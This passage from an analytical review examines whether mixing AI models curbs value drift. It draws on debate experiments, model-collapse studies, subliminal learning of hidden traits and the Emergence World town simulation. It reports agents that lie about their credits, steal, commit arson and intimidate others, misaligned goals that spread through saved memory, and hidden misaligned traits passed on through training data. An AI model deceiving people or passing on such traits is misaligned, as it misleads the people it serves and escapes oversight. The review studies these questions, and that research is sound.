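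The case for the layered approach has also weakened. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) replaced the different models with repeated answers from the single best one. The repeated answers beat the mixture on many popular benchmarks, particularly when the models in the mixture differed in quality, as expected from the ambiguity decomposition.

### When right answers are lost

Wynn and colleagues studied groups in which debate makes the answers worse. They formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, listed from strongest to weakest, and compared the vote on the first answers with the vote after two rounds of debate. The table shows some of their results, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

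| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 74.8% (−0.8) | 82.2% (+0.8) | 94.4% (+0.4) |
| Three Llama | 58.6% (−4.4) | 57.8% (−3.8) | 84.2% (−3.4) |
| Three Mistral | 39.4% (−5.0) | 24.4% (−9.2) | 46.4% (+2.8) |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 50.2% (−8.0) | 43.6% (−8.2) | 75.8% (−6.8) |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 72.4% (−2.2) | 80.8% (−2.0) | 93.0% (−0.4) |
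| One of each | 65.4% (−1.2) | 63.4% (+5.6) | 90.2% (+3.4) |

Adding one Mistral agent to two Llama agents made debate more harmful on all three tasks than among Llama agents alone. Even two GPT-4o-mini agents lost a little accuracy when they debated with a Mistral agent. Across all the debates, agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and promising them a reward for correct answers didn't help.

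The results from Wynn and colleagues are good evidence of corruption, but they don't show that mixing causes it, because debate also harmed several of the single-model groups. The study tested seven kinds of mixed group on three tasks. The change in accuracy was better than the mixture baseline in 11 of the 21 cases, worse in 9 and the same in 1. Groups that combined only GPT-4o-mini and Llama beat the baseline in five of six cases, while groups that combined only Llama and Mistral fell below it in five of six. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, but they suggest that the choice of models matters more than mixing itself.

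Part of the problem seems to be that weaker models can't tell good arguments from bad ones. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. But on logic puzzles with eight characters, agents corrected their mistakes 80% of the time when teamed with gpt-5-mini, and 93% of the time when teamed with the weaker gpt-4.1-mini. The stronger model's reasoning may have been too hard for the others to follow. In *SLMJury* (2026), where small models graded answers, a debate among three different Qwen models scored 84.5%, while the best of the three scored 87.8% alone.

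Single-model groups have a different weakness. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate hard general-knowledge questions. After debating, they were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when five copies answered separately. The debate was about as accurate overall as a vote using similar compute, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the loss of dissent. An operator who relies on disagreement to flag possible errors would get no warning on those questions.

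A different model may help most when one member argues in bad faith. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) placed a malicious agent in a panel of models from the same family, then replaced one honest member with an honest model from a different family. The panel improved in every setting. This fairly directly supports the idea that a different model can help correct the group, though the new model's ability may matter as well as its origin.

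### Counting both kinds of change

In debates run by Ferreira and colleagues, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%, counting each agent's work on each problem as one case. The average agent's accuracy therefore rose by 3.6 percentage points.

Whether a group gains also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Let p be the share that starts out right, c the chance that an agent corrects a wrong answer, and d the chance that it abandons a right one. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows, the change in accuracy is then

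(1 − p)c − pd

and it turns negative once p exceeds c/(c + d). Ferreira and colleagues' counts don't include a starting share, so suppose it was 80%. Debate then corrected 76 of 200 wrong answers, so c is 0.38, and corrupted 40 of 800 right ones, so d is 0.05. The two kinds of change balance at 0.38/0.43, or about 88%. With the same rates, a group that starts at 95% would lose almost 3 points, even though its agents are still over seven times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

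This could matter for value drift because, in a group that starts out behaving well, far more agents can get worse than can improve. If nine of the ten agents in a workspace stay within the budget, discussing it helps on average only if the tenth is more than nine times as likely to start doing so as each of the others is to stop.

Majority voting can be as accurate as debate even when debate makes the average agent more accurate. If two of three agents are right and they persuade the third, average accuracy rises from 67% to 100%, but the majority answer was already right. The usual comparison with voting scores only the group's answer, so it leaves out this improvement. The improvement would matter in a workspace, where each agent acts on its own view.

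### Why discussion might change nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation for debate's weak results. It first compares debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using groups of five copies of a small model. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single agent averaged 62.0%, the best form of debate 69.9%, and a vote on the agents' first answers 72.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 72.1%, 73.8% and 76.9%.

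In their model of debate, each agent holds a number of imaginary tokens for each possible answer. It picks an answer at random, with probabilities given by its tokens. It then reads n answers, including its own, and adds one token for each. If an agent has s tokens, of which a share p are on the right answer, and the agents it reads have an average share of p̄, its expected share after the round is

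(sp + np̄) / (s + n)

If p̄ equals p, this is p. So an agent's belief in the right answer may rise or fall in any one debate, but on average it stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

For example, an agent with three tokens on the right answer and two on a wrong one has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. It reads five answers, each with a 60% chance of being right. If all five are right, its belief rises to 0.8, and if only one is, it falls to 0.4. On average three are right, so its expected belief stays at 0.6.

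The proof requires p̄ to equal p, which holds if all the agents start with identical beliefs and read each other's answers. The model also assumes that agents count every answer equally, whatever argument supports it. Real agents might give more weight to a sound argument than to a bad one, in which case debate would improve their answers.

The measurements fit the theory only roughly. Average accuracy stayed nearly flat over five rounds on most benchmarks, but for Qwen on formal logic it fell from 49% to 40%. Whether debate beats voting also depends on how researchers extract final answers from the agents' text. On school maths, debate won by 75% to 67% with a method from earlier work, but voting won by 94% to 89% with Choi and colleagues' more reliable method.

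### What changes when the agents differ

In a mixed group, the agents start with different beliefs, so the theorem no longer applies to each of them. Choi and colleagues show that the group's pooled belief is still a martingale if every agent reads all the others and all the agents hold the same total number of tokens. An agent's belief is harder to change when it holds more tokens, so the token condition means that all the agents' beliefs are equally hard to change.

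Choi and colleagues don't work out what happens without it, but their update rule gives the answer directly. An agent's stubbornness is λ = s/(s + n), as in the transmission chains, and if everyone reads everyone, the expected change in the group's average belief over one round is

Cov(λ, p)

As in Navarro and colleagues' mixed chains, the average moves towards the view of the more stubborn agents. Suppose one agent has a belief of 0.9 in the right answer and another has 0.5, for an average of 0.7. If the first agent's stubbornness is 0.8 and the second's is 0.5, their beliefs move to 0.86 and 0.60 after one round, and the average rises to 0.73. If the stubbornness values are swapped, their beliefs move to 0.80 and 0.54, and the average falls to 0.67.

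Other researchers have looked for ways to make debate favour right answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that more varied first answers raise the chance that the group starts out well but don't change how the debate then unfolds. If agents also state their confidence, and confident agents are right more often, right answers gain influence and belief in them rises on average. Training may help too. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), a group of two different Qwen models trained for debate gained an average of 5.0 points from debating.

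### From facts to values

On factual questions, agents can check an answer independently of the debate. An agent that doubts another agent's arithmetic, for example, can redo the sum. To show how much such a check could help, Choi and colleagues locked in each agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, the average accuracy of their Qwen groups was 83%, compared with 71% without locking. Agents that disagree about how much weight loyalty deserves have no similar check, so the more persuasive or more stubborn agent may win whether or not its values are better.

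False arguments can be more persuasive than true ones, even on factual questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), AI judges read arguments for a true and a false statement. For some judges, debate helped or harmed depending on which argument came first. In one condition, the accuracy of Qwen judges that already leaned towards the false statement fell from 30.7% to 4.1%, while their confidence rose.

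None of the accuracy comparisons above measured the agents' values before and after debate, so the accuracy gains don't show that a group's values are stable. A group could get better at mathematics while its members talked each other into overspending.

A few studies have scored debates on ethical or safety questions. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), pairs of models judged questions about cultural norms and exchanged feedback once. Debate improved the individual models' accuracy in 19 of 21 settings, by about 7% on average. But the models did at least as well in 12 of the 21 settings by reflecting on their own answers as with debate, so a second model may not be necessary for much of the gain.

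Choi and colleagues also had agents choose the more helpful or harmless of two replies, with human preferences as the right answer. Debate made little difference. This was a weak test of values, though, because the small models scored around 50%, about the same as guessing, and the groups weren't mixed.

Yang and colleagues' safety experiments are more relevant because they compared groups of copies of one model with mixed groups. The researchers sent agents harmful requests, some designed to get around safety training, and had another model judge whether the final reply was harmful. Debate among copies of one model led to more harmful replies than asking the model directly. In mixed groups, the rate of harmful replies fell gradually during the debate. In the same study, mixing models brought little benefit in mathematics.

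They explain that copies of one model tended to adopt each other's unsafe but helpful answers, while agents in mixed groups adopted safe answers from the others. This fits the fact that models differ greatly in how often they give unsafe replies, so a mixed group is more likely to include at least one that refuses. *RedDebate* (2025) similarly reports that the more the agents' first replies differed in meaning, the more of the unsafe ones had become safe by the final round.

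Mixing models may therefore improve safety more than the results on factual questions suggest. But refusals of harmful requests spread unusually easily, because developers train most models to refuse them and reading another agent's refusal prompts behavior the model has already learned. Agents might not resist an excuse for taking more than their share of the budget in the same way, and a debate scored on refusals wouldn't reveal that.

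## Diversity when models learn from each other's outputs

Training on text from other models changes a model's weights, which a debate does not, so the effect can outlast the group. Developers already do this deliberately, as with Orca, a model fine-tuned on replies from ChatGPT and GPT-4 that Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) cite as an example in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*. It also happens by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, which now includes writing by many different models. In the shared workspace, it would happen if the operator saved two weeks of messages and fine-tuned all ten agents on them.

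### Splitting one dataset among several models

When models train repeatedly on model-written text, rare content disappears and the models get worse at predicting real text, which researchers call model collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tested whether several models resist collapse better than one.

They started with identical copies of a small language model, either OPT-125M or GPT-2, and a fixed set of Wikipedia text of about 800,000 tokens (word pieces). They split the text at random into 1, 2, 4 or 16 equal parts and gave each part to one model. Each of the ten rounds then had three steps:

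1. Each model trains on its current share of the data, which in the first round is real Wikipedia text.
2. Each model reads passages from its original share and writes a continuation of each one.
3. The researchers pool and shuffle all the continuations, then divide them equally among the models as the next round's training data.

The total amount of data stayed the same, so each of 16 models trained on only a sixteenth of it. After every round, Hodel and West measured the models' perplexity on real Wikipedia text that they had kept aside. If a model gives the N tokens of a text probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

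exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

A model with a perplexity of 30 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. To compare groups over a given number of rounds, the researchers averaged perplexity across the models and all the rounds so far.

By this measure, a single model did best only over fewer than four rounds for OPT-125M and fewer than three for GPT-2. Over all ten rounds, four models did best for both. The single model started well but deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly, because each model had seen so little text, but improved over time. When Hodel and West ran OPT-125M for 20 rounds, the best number of models kept growing. With versions of about 350 million parameters, the best number was already 16 after ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the model-written text with real text in each round barely changed the best number.

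Hodel and West suggest that text improves a model only if it is closer to real writing than what the model would already produce. A model's own output can't be much closer, so training on it mostly reinforces the model's errors. Text from a model that learned from other articles may contain something new. However, splitting the data also exposes each model to less of the bad text in later rounds, which helps regardless of diversity. Their checks suggest that this isn't the whole explanation and that adding models isn't enough by itself. Two identical models that each trained on the full dataset still collapsed.

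This is only indirect evidence about value drift, because perplexity doesn't measure values. A model can predict encyclopedia text well and still be dishonest, and a group whose members have all learned the same excuse for overspending might show no change in perplexity.

The models in the main experiment also began as identical copies, so their diversity came entirely from data, not from architecture or provider. In one supplementary test, Hodel and West paired OPT-125M with GPT-2 and trained both on the same text. Each model had lower perplexity than when paired with a copy of itself, so the mixed pair beat its mixture baseline. However, the test covered only one pair of very small models.

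### Sharing outputs makes models more alike

Models that train on each other's outputs can lose the diversity that helps them. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) found that language models learned concepts missing from their own training data but became more alike on tasks they shared. Wei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, which they tested on image generators. In their model, each generator trains on some real data of its own and on outputs from itself and others.

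A simple case shows how this works. Suppose each model learns a single number, how often to report its spending honestly. For each part of its own real data, it trains on r parts of text pooled equally from all the models. If the rate of honest reporting is μ in its own data and p in the pool, it learns the rate

(μ + rp)/(1 + r) = λμ + (1 − λ)p, with λ = 1/(1 + r)

This is the same formula as for learners in a transmission chain, except that resistance to change now comes from keeping real data rather than from a firm prior. For example, if two models' own data show rates of 20% and 80%, and both train on equal parts of real and pooled text, they settle at 35% and 65%. This halves the gap between them but leaves their average at 50%. If the second model uses three parts pooled text to one part real, they settle at 30% and 50%. The average falls to 40% because the model that keeps more of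 its own data pulls the other towards it.

Wei and colleagues also showed that repeated retraining is guaranteed to settle down if each model uses little enough synthetic data. The limit for this guarantee is lower when groups of models feed each other's outputs back in strong loops. If the models use no real data, λ is zero, and only their own leanings keep the group from drifting.

### What a retraining chain amplifies

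In theory, a chain of identical learners ends up at their shared prior. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* ran such chains with retraining, one using LLaMA-2-7B and the other Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Only the text passed from one generation to the next, so any change had to come from the text rather than from repeated training of the same weights.

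Rare forms disappeared before common ones, and irregular word forms became more regular. The researchers also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose to a peak of 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When they started with artificially regular text, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. Someone running a shorter experiment could therefore have mistaken the early rise for a lasting improvement.

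In one version, a larger model graded the passages on tests such as whether a reader could answer questions from them, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring 70%. This sustained the structure, whereas keeping a random 70% did not. The effect also appeared with a grader from a different model family.

The study measured grammar, but something similar could happen to conduct. If agents in a workspace object to overspending in only a few messages, retraining on their logs might remove the habit of objecting because it is rare. Retraining on only the highest-scoring messages could prevent that, provided the grader scores objections highly. A grader that scores only task completion might preserve the overspending. Since each chain used a single model, the experiment can't show whether a mixed population would lose rare behaviour more slowly.

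### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In these studies, models learn what the text visibly contains. The hidden transfer that Tang and colleagues studied works differently, because the data seem to have nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

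1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They train a student model on the remaining replies without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

After being trained only on numbers, students often name cats far more than they did before. The effect also occurs when the training data is computer code or written-out reasoning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misaligned behaviour, not just harmless preferences, transferred even when the student wrote all the training text and the teacher only scored it.

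Cloud and colleagues found that passing a hidden trait through numbers largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. If this holds widely, it is the clearest way a mixed group could block value drift, because a hidden trait would pass between copies of one model but mostly not to models with a different base.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small change δ to those weights gives the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights affect the model's output on number prompts. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

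ηJᵀJδ

where η is the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take the inner product of the two changes:

δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever the trait affects the numbers. For example, in a model with two weights, where J = (1, 2) and δ = (0.1, 0.3), the outputs differ by 0.7 and the student's step is proportional to (0.7, 1.4). The step raises both weights, as the teacher's change did, even though the data contain no reference to the trait.

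A student with different starting weights has no such guarantee. Its numbers differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to cats, and changing its weights to bring the numbers closer may not affect which animal it prefers. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers a step near the shared starting point, not a whole training run. The proof also doesn't rule out transfer between different models.

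Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity. Training on the numbers gave the student a similar pattern, and undoing the change along that pattern removed over half of the trait-related behaviour.

Different models represent the same concept with different patterns, which would explain the barrier between them. Blank and colleagues tested this by adding each model's pattern to that model as it predicted number sequences from a biased teacher. The patterns reliably helped models predict sequences from their own teachers. But OLMo-3's patterns made it worse at predicting sequences from Qwen2.5.

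### How strong the barrier is

Two newer studies compared students built on the same model as the teacher with students built on a different model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained a Qwen and a Llama student on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model told to love cats. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. Its teacher had learned to count letters in a text, and its students trained on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. The table also includes the number experiments by Tang and colleagues.

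| Study | Measure | Same model as teacher | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Answers naming cats after training | 57% to 80% | A few percent |
| Tang and colleagues | Median rise in the probability of naming the animal | 35.3 points (Pythia) | 2.5 points (Pythia and OLMo) |
| *Beyond Owls* | Gain in letter-counting accuracy | 16.8 to 32.5 points | 0.2 points |

The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers after training, which seems to be a real effect, since it had named them in none of 1,000 answers before. Tang and colleagues' medians include only students that beat every comparison student, so they overstate the typical effect, especially between different models. The barrier is evidently strong in these experiments, but incomplete.

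Another of Tang and colleagues' experiments is a more serious challenge, because using a teacher from another lineage did not reliably protect the student. The student wrote ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. A liking for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of the 30, the teacher from a different model transmitted more of this preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model.

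However, part of that signal was not very hidden, because the teacher's probabilities include the probability of the word "bear". When the researchers limited the training signal to the teacher's most likely tokens and removed animal names from it, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million, but some of the preference still passed between copies of the same model. Agents that only exchange messages don't reveal these probabilities, though developers often use them to train a small model to imitate a larger one.

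Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. Tang and colleagues found that a model's ability to transmit a trait and its ability to acquire one develop separately during its original training. In a mixed population, a model that transmits well and acquires little would have the same kind of advantage that a stubborn agent has in a conversation.

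### Is subliminal learning an artefact?

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is a by-product of one training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

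Feng and colleagues answered this in November. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, but lower ranks need larger steps. With a suitable rate for each, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. With 25,800 number sequences, students named cats 87% of the time at that rank but 3% when all their weights were trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues had separately found transfer without LoRA in a small Pythia model. Transfer therefore doesn't require LoRA, though the amount depends heavily on how the student is trained.

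Nief and colleagues' other main finding, which is harder to dismiss, is that whether a learned trait appears can depend on the system prompt. They gave a Qwen student a system prompt that called it ChatGPT and trained it on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. The student then named wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers with that prompt, but in about 1% with Qwen's usual prompt. A developer who tests a model under one prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

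The student may also acquire a slightly different trait from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one preference changed the probability of 29 others. In 75.3% of 900 tests, another preference, often a closely related one, gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that liked emerald increased its student's preference for green more than for emerald. In the workspace, an overspending agent's student might pick up a related fault, such as hiding its costs, which a test for overspending alone wouldn't reveal. Zhao and Zhong used only teachers and students from the same model, so their results aren't evidence for or against the barrier between lineages.

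### Traits that any model can learn

A different lineage offers much less protection when the training text openly shows a trait. If an agent writes that overspending is fine because the work is urgent, any capable model trained on its messages can learn that argument, just as Orca learned from ChatGPT's replies.

Some data fall between the two cases. In phantom transfer experiments, a teacher with a preference, such as one for Catholicism, answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes the answers that seem to reveal it. Unlike most number sequences, the remaining answers readily transfer the preference to other model families. Feng and colleagues found that about one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they filtered newly generated answers with a different judge, students in one setting named Catholicism about half as often. This suggests that traces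 of meaning carry much of the preference between model families.

Text that agents save for later can have the same effect without any training. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that later agents, including some running on more capable models, took up misaligned goals that earlier agents had saved in memory.

The two kinds of transfer call for different precautions. Suppose the operator of the workspace fine-tunes all ten agents on their shared logs, and one agent on model 1 has a bad leaning that isn't visible in its messages. If three of the agents run on model 1, only the other two on that model are likely to absorb much of the leaning. If all ten run on model 1, the other nine would be exposed. If the agent instead posts its excuses openly, all nine could learn them in either group, but the operator has a better chance of finding and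 deleting those messages before training.

Filtering and mixing could therefore each catch some of what the other misses, as long as the models really come from different lineages. Mixing would also have a drawback, because the barrier applies to good traits too. A well-behaved model could still teach the others good traits that show in its text, but those that don't show would mostly stay within its own lineage.

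## Mixed populations in long simulations and on public platforms

Most mixed-group experiments so far have lasted a few dozen rounds at most, which gives agents little time to form grudges, alliances or habits. Longer studies have looser controls. In the best known, *Emergence World*, Akkil and colleagues left ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The mixed version of the town made headlines because Claude agents that had been peaceful among themselves reportedly turned to theft and intimidation.

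### Five towns with the same rules

Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI set up five versions of the town. In four, all ten agents ran on the same model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two GPT-5-mini and two Claude agents. Every version had the same ten characters, including a risk researcher, a conflict mediator and a resource strategist, and the same rules against theft, violence, arson and deception.

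Each agent constantly loses energy and dies when it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can get more by winning its neighbours' votes for its achievements, asking for a gift, or stealing. The agents can also pass laws and vote to remove one another. They keep diaries and records of their relationships, so an injury can still affect how they act days later.

The prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, then states that physical violence is a crime. The violation counts may therefore partly measure how readily a model plays a dramatic role.

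The table combines totals from the company's blog post with voting figures from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 58 | 98% |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 26 | 73% |
| Grok | 0 (lasted about 4 days) | 183 | 10 | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (lasted 7 days) | 2 | 2 | No votes cast |
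| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 | 63% |

The Claude agents approved almost every proposal and added 32 articles to their town's constitution. The mixed town voted and disagreed more than any other, but still added 15 articles, compared with 12 in the Gemini town and none in the other two. GPT-5-mini's agents broke few rules, mostly because they did very little and failed to take the actions they needed to survive.

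Accounts of the voting differ slightly. Gizmodo reports that 37% of the mixed town's proposals were rejected, but Akkil and colleagues define the measure as a share of individual votes. In their blog post, they place the town within a healthy range of 55% to 85% in favour, while in their paper they put it close to 55%, the level below which they speak of gridlock. A law needed support from 70% of all agents, so with 63% of votes in favour, many proposals would have failed even though most voters supported them.

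### Did peaceful Claude agents turn coercive?

Akkil and colleagues wrote in the blog post that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when they lived among other models, and suggested that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The press repeated the point. Desmarais (2026) reported in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* that Claude agents had contributed to crime in the mixed town, and the news site DigiconAsia wrote that outcomes there had worsened.

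The paper's breakdown of violations by agent makes Claude's part look very small. This table gives violations per 100 actions.

| Model | Agents in mixed town | Violations in mixed town | Rate in mixed town | Rate in its own town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 219 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok | 3 | 10 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude | 2 | 3 | 0.04% | 0% |

Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations. The two Claude agents committed three in 8,168 actions. Kade committed all three in one dispute with Flora, and Lovely committed none. Flora had been burning buildings since the fourth day. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned Kade's home and twice set fire to the library, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice.

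Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift: an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. Kade did something in the mixed town that no Claude agent did in the Claude town, but it acted only against the agent that had burned its home. That looks more like retaliation than like imitating a local custom. If Kade had picked up stealing from its peers, it would presumably have stolen from bystanders too.

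It is also unclear whether Kade had changed. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town and 4,122 in the mixed one. An agent that retaliates on average once every 4,122 actions has about a 64% chance of taking 1,826 actions without retaliating. The other nine Claude agents in the Claude town also kept the rules, so the difference between the towns is probably real, but nobody there had given them a reason to retaliate.

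In the mixed town, the Grok agents' violation rate fell to about a tenth of what it was among copies of themselves, by far the largest change in the table. In an interview for Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil said that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. If this were the main influence in the mixed town, the Grok agents' violation rate should have risen.

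The paper attributes Grok's improvement to a "surrounding low-violation majority", but a page later it describes the Claude agents in the same town as living among a "high-violation majority". By number of agents, the first description is more accurate, because eight of the ten committed fewer than ten violations each.

Grok may have improved in the mixed town because Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, found no other agent willing to feud. In the Grok town, violence began when Blackbox punched Anchor, the conflict mediator, who hit back within the same minute. Theft and threats followed within 90 minutes. In the mixed town, Blackbox again ran on Grok and committed nine of Grok's ten violations, but Anchor ran on Gemini and committed only three in the whole run.

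Grok's improvement in the mixed town could be partly due to its agents having calmer roles. The conflict mediator is instructed to use "physical confrontations" to raise the stakes. A Grok agent played that part in the Grok town, but a Gemini agent played it in the mixed town, where the three Grok agents were a scientist, an architect and Blackbox. Akkil and colleagues reply that rates depend on the model and not the role, because the risk researcher had a rate of 3.6% on Grok and 0.07% on Claude. That difference shows that the model matters, but the role could matter too. Comparing the same three characters in both towns would be fairer, and the company has released logs that should make this possible.

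### Lies that leave no trace in the crime figures

The violation counts cover only acts with a dedicated tool, such as arson, and exclude what agents say. To find lies, Akkil and colleagues had a language model flag possible deception in 70,489 actions, then checked each flag against the town's records. Typically, the lying agent told its neighbours it had no credits and was about to shut down, when the ledger showed it had some.

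By this measure the Claude town was the worst, with 18 verified cases, not counting 11 from experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how others reacted. In the headline of *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, Angelo (2026) called Claude the safest of the models, which was true of crimes but not of honesty. In the mixed town, 10 of the 12 verified cases came from Gemini agents and none came from Claude agents.

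So Claude agents seem to have become more honest when mixed with other models, the opposite of what was reported, but the evidence for that is weak too. A lie sent to five neighbours counts as five cases, and all of the Claude town's flags, experiments included, came from about six episodes. At that rate, two Claude agents would produce only about one episode on average, so finding none could easily be luck. The model had also flagged four messages by Claude agents in the mixed town, which were truthful, though not blameless, offers of credits in exchange for votes.

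Gemini agents changed more, and for the worse. The ten in the all-Gemini town told five verified lies, while the three in the mixed town told ten. Even if all eight flags that couldn't be checked in the Gemini town were also lies, its rate would be 1.3 per agent, compared with 3.3 in the mixed town. Their violation rate fell over the same period, so a study that counted only crimes would have recorded an improvement.

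### The mixed town against its baseline

Akkil and colleagues compare the five towns with one another and not with a mixture baseline, but their figures are enough to calculate one. For the violation rate, it is

0.3 × 5.3% + 0.3 × 4.6% + 0.2 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 0% ≈ 3.1%

Applying the same weights to the rates in the mixed town gives 1.5%, or about half. The next table shows this result alongside other ways of making the comparison.

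| Measure | Claude town | Mixture baseline | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, each agent counted equally | 0% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| Violation rate, each action counted equally | 0% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Total crimes, from the blog post | 0 | 260 | 352 |
| Verified deceptions | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Agents alive at the end | 10 | 5 | 3 |

The mixed town looks much worse than the Claude town on every measure except honesty. Six of its ten agents ran on the two models that broke the rules most, so we would expect some disorder even if the agents had no influence on each other. Its violation rates were lower than we would expect from that mix of models, and the Grok agents accounted for about four-fifths of the difference.

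Weighting by actions narrows the gap, because Claude agents performed about half of the actions in the mixed town. A town can appear more law-abiding just because its best-behaved agents take the most actions.

In total, however, the mixed town had more crimes than the baseline, 352 against about 260. But that baseline is too low because the Grok town died out after about four days. If it had continued at the same pace for all 15 days, it would have had nearly 700 crimes, and the baseline would be about 410. Whether the mixed town comes out better or worse on this measure therefore depends on how long each agent lived.

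The total is also in doubt. The blog post and the press give 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and neither source explains the difference. The paper defines a crime as a successful punch, theft or arson (Gizmodo noted that the experiment didn't seem to define one), but its breakdown also includes Kade's threat. It also lists 28 arsons by Flora in a table and 56 in an appendix. If 352 is right, the mixed town's rate per action was about 2.1%, hardly below the action-weighted baseline of 2.3%. The improvement on violations is therefore less certain than the first row of the table suggests.

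All the Claude and Gemini agents survived the 15 days in their own towns, so the five in the mixed town were expected to survive too. Only three agents of any kind did, so at least two Claude or Gemini agents died. Their neighbours' crimes may have contributed. A thief can take up to ten credits at once. Agents recharge at home, and a fire keeps everyone out of a home for four hours. An agent could die this way without anyone's values changing, just as the mixed team in the orchard game ran out of apples.

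The deaths also make the crime curve harder to interpret. Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, which the paper suggests may be a sign of internal restraint. The blog post gives a simpler reason, that seven agents had died by then. One of the deaths may have been a kind of correction, because Mira, one of the two worst offenders, cast the deciding vote for its own removal in one of the towns. The blog post doesn't name the town, but it was most likely the mixed one, since the Claude and Gemini towns had no deaths.

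Akkil and colleagues conclude in the blog post that mixing "may partially mitigate runaway escalation". This is a fair reading of the violation rates, but it fits the figures for deception and survival much less well.

### How far one run can be trusted

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but report one representative run of each. They say the general character of each town was consistent across runs, though the numbers varied, and they describe their observations as illustrations, not causal claims. Press coverage mostly left out these caveats.

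The small number of agents is a bigger problem than the number of actions. Anchor and Flora ran on the same Gemini model, but Anchor committed 3 violations and Flora committed 114. If Flora had behaved like Anchor, the mixed town's total would have dropped from 237 to 126. With only three agents on a model, one agent's behavior can determine whether that model appears to have improved or got worse.

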